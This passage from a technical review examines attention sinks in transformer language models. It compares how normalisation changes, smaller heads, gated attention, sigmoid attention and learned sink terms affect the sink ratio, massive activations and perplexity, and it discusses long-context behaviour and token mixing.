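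Their sink ratio uses the usual threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, but it counts a head if any token in the first half of the text exceeds the threshold. Moving a sink from the first token to the fifth therefore doesn't lower the score.

| Change to the 7B model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation at the end of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
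| Second normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension 8 instead of 128, still 32 heads | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Head dimension 8, with 512 heads | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |

### Sinks without spikes

A second normalisation at the end of each block (sandwich normalisation) limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, and this alone removed most of the spike. When Sun and colleagues also applied the input normalisation only to queries and keys, the largest activation fell to 92. They conclude that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But the value vectors in this version come from unnormalised input, so a spike in the thousands would reach them at full size, and training may have avoided spikes for that reason.

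DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a spike in one channel can't shrink the others. Suppose a token has the values 1 and −2 in two ordinary channels and 800 in a third. Ordinary normalisation reduces the first two almost to zero. Halving each value and applying tanh gives 0.46, −0.76 and 1.00, which keeps the token's own content. A spike therefore can't turn different tokens into the same vector, so spikes can't produce sinks in the usual way. The model with DynamicTanh still had the most sinks of any in the table. Sun and colleagues report that it uses the first token as a stable reference, but they don't trace how.

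None of these changes to normalisation made perplexity worse, so a 7B model doesn't need massive activations. Sinks still formed during training without their usual mechanism, which suggests that they are useful to a softmax model, or at least very easy for it to form. The experiments provide less evidence about outlier features. These are usually defined as having a magnitude of at least 6, so a model whose largest value is 92 could still have many, and its sinks could still depend on them to tag tokens.

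Changes to the feed-forward block didn't remove sinks either. Replacing every feed-forward block with extra attention layers raised the sink ratio to 73.9%, and switching the block to the older GeLU design raised it to 69.3% with no change in perplexity. The over-mixing account predicts the first rise, since such a model has more mixing and nothing to counteract it. But because changing the block's design also raised the ratio, the first rise may have little to do with mixing.

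### Smaller heads

Shrinking the heads removed most of the sinks but made the model worse. Sun and colleagues explain that a head with few dimensions cannot separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. The model also got worse partly because 32 heads of dimension 8 have only a sixteenth of the original attention capacity. Using 512 such heads restored that capacity and lowered perplexity from 11.3 to 10.7, while the sink ratio rose only to 11.0%.

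This last model doesn't fit easily with the over-mixing account. The path sum in Barbero and colleagues' bound grows with the number of heads, so a model with 512 heads per layer should need more sinks than one with 32, but it has far fewer. Each small head carries less information, which may offset the larger number of heads. If so, the number of heads is a poor guide to how much mixing a model has to control.

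Models with an added gate do well with almost no sinks, although in the other ablations a higher sink ratio usually came with lower perplexity. Doubling the training tokens raised the ratio to 63.3% and lowered perplexity to 9.5, while poorly chosen learning rates usually lowered the ratio and raised perplexity. Sun and colleagues call the ratio a proxy for healthy optimisation, but it is a loose one, since keeping the learning rate high to the end of training raised both the ratio, to 56.8%, and perplexity, to 10.7.

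### Gated attention

A gate gives each head a direct way to write nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried gates at five places in the attention block. The best place was just after the head has averaged the value vectors. If $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, $\tilde{x}_i$ the token's normalised vector and $W_G$ a learned matrix, the gated output is

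$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W_G\,\tilde{x}_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. When the gate's input is −4, only 1.8% of the head's output in that channel gets through, wherever the head has put its attention.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any token, on 400 billion tokens. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU from 58.79 to 60.82. It did better than adding query heads or experts, which added at least as many parameters. A smaller version with one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.792. The extra running time was below 2%.

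With the gate, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% averaged over layers, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. The Qwen team at Alibaba, which led this work, later used the gate in its Qwen3-Next models.

Perplexity may have improved for reasons other than the loss of sinks, so the gain doesn't show that sinks hurt the model. A gate on the value vectors, applied before the averaging, reached a perplexity of 5.820, nearly four-fifths of the full gain. Such a gate depends on the token that supplies the value, so it can't turn a head off for one attending token and leave it on for another, which a sink can do. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the non-linear step that a gate adds between the value and output matrices, a benefit unrelated to sinks.

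Sun and colleagues repeated the test in their 7B model and varied what the gate could respond to.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel, reading the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head, reading the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, reading the token's current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
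| Reading only the token's original embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Reading only the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| One fixed learned factor per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Sinks nearly vanish only when each head has its own gate, computed from the token's contextual representation. A fixed factor can weaken a head for every token, but it can't turn the head off for only some of them. This is the strongest evidence so far that sinks act as a switch, because the gates that fail to replace them lack the ability that a head needs under the no-op account. It is also consistent with the proof that a single softmax head needs a sink for certain tasks, since that proof doesn't cover gated heads.

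The results are a bigger problem for the tagging account. Zhang and colleagues argued that losing later sinks hurts few-shot learning, but Qiu and colleagues' gated models did better than the ungated ones on few-shot tests. Either those tests don't require tagging, or gated models still tag in some way that the sink measures miss. Qiu and colleagues counted only attention to the first token. Sun and colleagues' ratio would register a strong sink on an early full stop, but not one that appears hundreds of tokens into a text.

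### Sigmoid attention and learned sink terms

A head can also write nothing if its weights don't have to sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each pair of tokens, so that token $i$ gives token $j$ the weight $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})$ regardless of the other tokens. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate fell from 45.11% to 2.46%, and there were no massive activations. Validation loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10, which raises perplexity by about 3%. In their 60-million-parameter models, the sigmoid version had the lower loss, 3.70 against 3.73 with softmax.

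In the small models, Gu and colleagues also divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they added up to one again, and the sink rate returned to 30.24%. So the sigmoid function doesn't prevent sinks by itself, and sinks depend on whether a head's attention weights must add up to a fixed total.

To write almost nothing, a sigmoid head must give every token a low score, whereas a softmax head needs only one high score, for the sink. If every token scores −10, the total sigmoid weight is only 0.045 for 1,000 tokens but 45 for a million. The total can approach the number of tokens, so a sigmoid model with poorly trained scores could mix far more than a softmax model. The sink rate doesn't capture this drawback, and Gu and colleagues didn't measure mixing.

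A third approach keeps the softmax and builds the sink into it. In gpt-oss, the built-in sink is one learned score $b$ per head, with no value vector. If $Z_i$ is the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over the real tokens, the head's output is its ordinary output multiplied by

$$\frac{Z_i}{e^{b}+Z_i} = \sigma(\log Z_i - b).$$

The learned term is therefore also a sigmoid gate. It takes the total strength of the head's matches as input, whereas Qiu and colleagues' gate takes the token's vector.

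The difference matters more as texts get longer. Suppose $b$ is 8.8 and no token is relevant, so all of them score zero. The head then passes on 1.5% of its output with 100 tokens, 13% with 1,000 and 99% with a million. A first-token sink with a fixed score of 8.8 fails in the same way. Qiu and colleagues' gate doesn't depend on length in this way, because its formula doesn't include the number of tokens.

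This may be one reason that gating helps on long texts. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). But both models had been extended beyond their training length, which can disrupt attention in other ways too.

Adding an explicit sink term moves a sink rather than removing it. Besides the extra key described earlier, Gu and colleagues tried a learned token at the start of every text and a learned key with a learned value in every head. Each absorbed nearly all of the first token's sinks without increasing the loss. The learned token still had massive activations, but these disappeared with the learned keys, presumably because a key stored in the weights doesn't have to be built from a residual vector. OpenAI did not release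 an otherwise identical version of gpt-oss without the term, so the model's good performance is weak evidence about what the term does. Even with the term, the first token in gpt-oss remains a sink.

### Do sinks keep attention local?

Sun and colleagues also propose that sinks bias heads towards short-range dependencies. The next word often depends mostly on the last few words, but an ordinary head attends to the whole text. Thousands of distant tokens can together outweigh a few nearby ones, even if each distant token has a low score. A sink could take the attention that would otherwise go to the distant tokens. As evidence, they report that sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens.

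A sink reduces a head's attention to all other tokens by the same factor, so it can't change the balance between near and distant ones. Suppose that four nearby tokens each score 3 and 1,000 distant ones each score 0. Without a sink, the nearby tokens together get 7% of the attention and the distant ones 93%. Adding a sink with a score of 8.8 reduces these shares to 1% and 13% without changing the ratio between them.

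The head attends locally only if some nearby token can score higher than the sink. If one of the four scores 12, it gets 95% of the attention despite the sink. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B works this way. The short-range account describes what many heads respond to when they are active. It doesn't give sinks a function beyond the no-op, and it doesn't conflict with the over-mixing account, since ignoring distant text also limits mixing.

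To test their proposal, Sun and colleagues changed which positions in a text counted towards the training loss.

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
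| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When training ignored predictions made from short contexts, the sink ratio collapsed. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly serve short-context prediction.

The sink measurements allow another explanation. The ratio always comes from texts of 64 tokens, but in the last four models no position below 1,024 ever counted towards the loss. The ratio therefore covers only positions where the model was never trained to predict anything. Tokens there may not use a sink, while later tokens still do. The spikes suggest this too, because in three of the four models they are about ten times larger than usual, which would be odd if the model no longer used them. Measuring attention from position 1,024 onwards would show whether later tokens still use sinks.

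The first three rows bear on over-mixing. In Barbero and colleagues' small models, longer training texts strengthened sinks until the effect levelled off. In these rows, a sixteenfold increase in length raises the ratio by only four percentage points. The effect may already have levelled off at 256 tokens in a 7B model. If so, the pressure from longer texts doesn't determine the number of sinks, because that pressure should keep growing with length.

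Gu and colleagues let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens. Small windows prevented sinks on the first token. That fits both accounts, since a small window leaves no distant text to exclude and little to mix. The result also follows partly from the setup, because later tokens can't attend to the first token once it falls outside their window.

### A million tokens

Some newer models combine gates with designs that avoid softmax attention in most layers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a growing cache. The other 24 use gated attention over the whole text. Its developers report benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

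*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) aims to fill that gap, but so far it reports results only for four tiny models of about a million parameters each. The models were trained to find a value planted among filler symbols in texts of 96 tokens, and were tested on texts of up to 768 tokens. The million-token measurement has been planned, with criteria for success fixed in advance, but not yet carried out.

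In the small models, an ordinary softmax design gave the first token 31.6% of its attention and a gated one gave it 26.1%. The paper calls this difference inconclusive, because three training runs of the ordinary design ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates were still mostly open after training, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' much larger model. Adding a gate is evidently not enough to remove the sink, and a model may not learn to use the gate in a short training run. The versions with linear attention had weaker sinks but never learned the task, so their results are weak evidence of how a working model of that kind behaves.

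A more informative experiment changed the training task so that only the final answer counted towards the loss. The first token's share of attention in the softmax model then fell to 4.9%, and accuracy did not drop. Gu and colleagues removed sinks by changing only the attention formula, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the objective produces the sink and the architecture doesn't. But the result supports the suspicion about Sun and colleagues' experiment, because here too the sink disappeared from positions where the model had no prediction to make. In a single trial run, sinks were also much weaker when the filler was more predictable, as the no-op account would lead one to expect, because heads then have more worth attending to.

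The planned test will count the sink problem as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length and other measures also pass, but at a million tokens an ordinary sink could meet that limit through dilution alone. A first token with a score of 8.8, against a million tokens that score zero, would get 0.7% of the attention, which is still thousands of times an even share. The small softmax model shows the start of this effect. Between 96 and 768 tokens, the first token's share fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, but rose from 30 to 97 times an even share. It is therefore still unknown whether gates remove sinks at a million tokens, and the answer will depend on whether one measures the first token's share of attention or the ratio of that share to an even one.

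### Mixing in models without sinks

The gated and sigmoid models show that good language models don't in general need sinks, contrary to Barbero and colleagues' suggestion that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long texts. The results are still consistent with their underlying claim that a deep model has to limit mixing, because a head with a closed gate adds nothing to the residual stream and so mixes nothing.

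Gated models may limit mixing more strictly than ungated ones. In Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, tokens other than the first get 53.3% of the attention. In the gated model they get 95.2%, but if the gates let through 11.6% on average, only about 11% of the full amount reaches the residual stream. This estimate is rough because the gates may open exactly where the head's output is large, and the model can learn larger output matrices to compensate. Still, it gives no reason to think that a model without sinks lets its tokens mix freely.

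*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. Su trained models of about 450 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, including an ordinary model, a gated model, and designs that feed early information about each token into every layer. He recorded the average cosine similarity between tokens, averaged over layers.

| Model | Attention to first token | Token similarity | Perplexity |
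|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.8% | 0.536 | 14.79 |
| Gated | 0.9% | 0.633 | 14.64 |
| First-layer values reused, no gate | 2.1% | 0.656 | 14.32 |
| Gated, all first-layer projections reused | 0.8% | 0.579 | 14.15 |
| Gated, separate input projections reused | 0.8% | 0.568 | 14.13 |
| Gated, separate projections, reuse adjusted for each token | 4.5% | 0.661 | 14.09 |

All five models with weaker sinks have more similar tokens than the ordinary model, as the over-mixing account predicts. But they also all have lower perplexity, so the extra similarity did no visible harm. Similarity also doesn't follow sink strength among the five. Two gated models with almost identical sinks differ by 0.065 in similarity, and the model with the strongest sink of the five has the most similar tokens.

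The cosine similarities are also a poor measure of mixing, because a vector that many heads add to every token raises them without carrying information between tokens. The gated model has 29 layers and the ordinary one 32, which affects an average over layers. Su's other measure gives the opposite result. Describing 99% of the variation between tokens took 880 directions in the gated model and 839 in the ordinary one, though the first token's spike may have lowered the ordinary model's figure by dominating the variation in the middle layers.

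Su also found no clear compression valley in the gated models. Such valleys come mostly from the first token's spike, so their absence is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the other tokens. He suggests that gates filter out irrelevant context gradually, at every layer, and so replace the abrupt filtering by sinks. The gated models that reuse early projections give this some support, because their gates close in the middle layers, roughly where sinks dominate ordinary models, and open again later.

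No one seems to have directly measured how far one token's influence spreads in a model trained without sinks. Barbero and colleagues' changed-word test could be repeated on a gated and an ungated model trained on the same data. This would avoid the main flaw of the original test, because it would not require removing a token that either model depends on. If the change spread about equally far in both models, the gate would be limiting mixing in place of the sink. If it spread much further in the gated model, the limit would be unnecessary, since that model performs at least as well.
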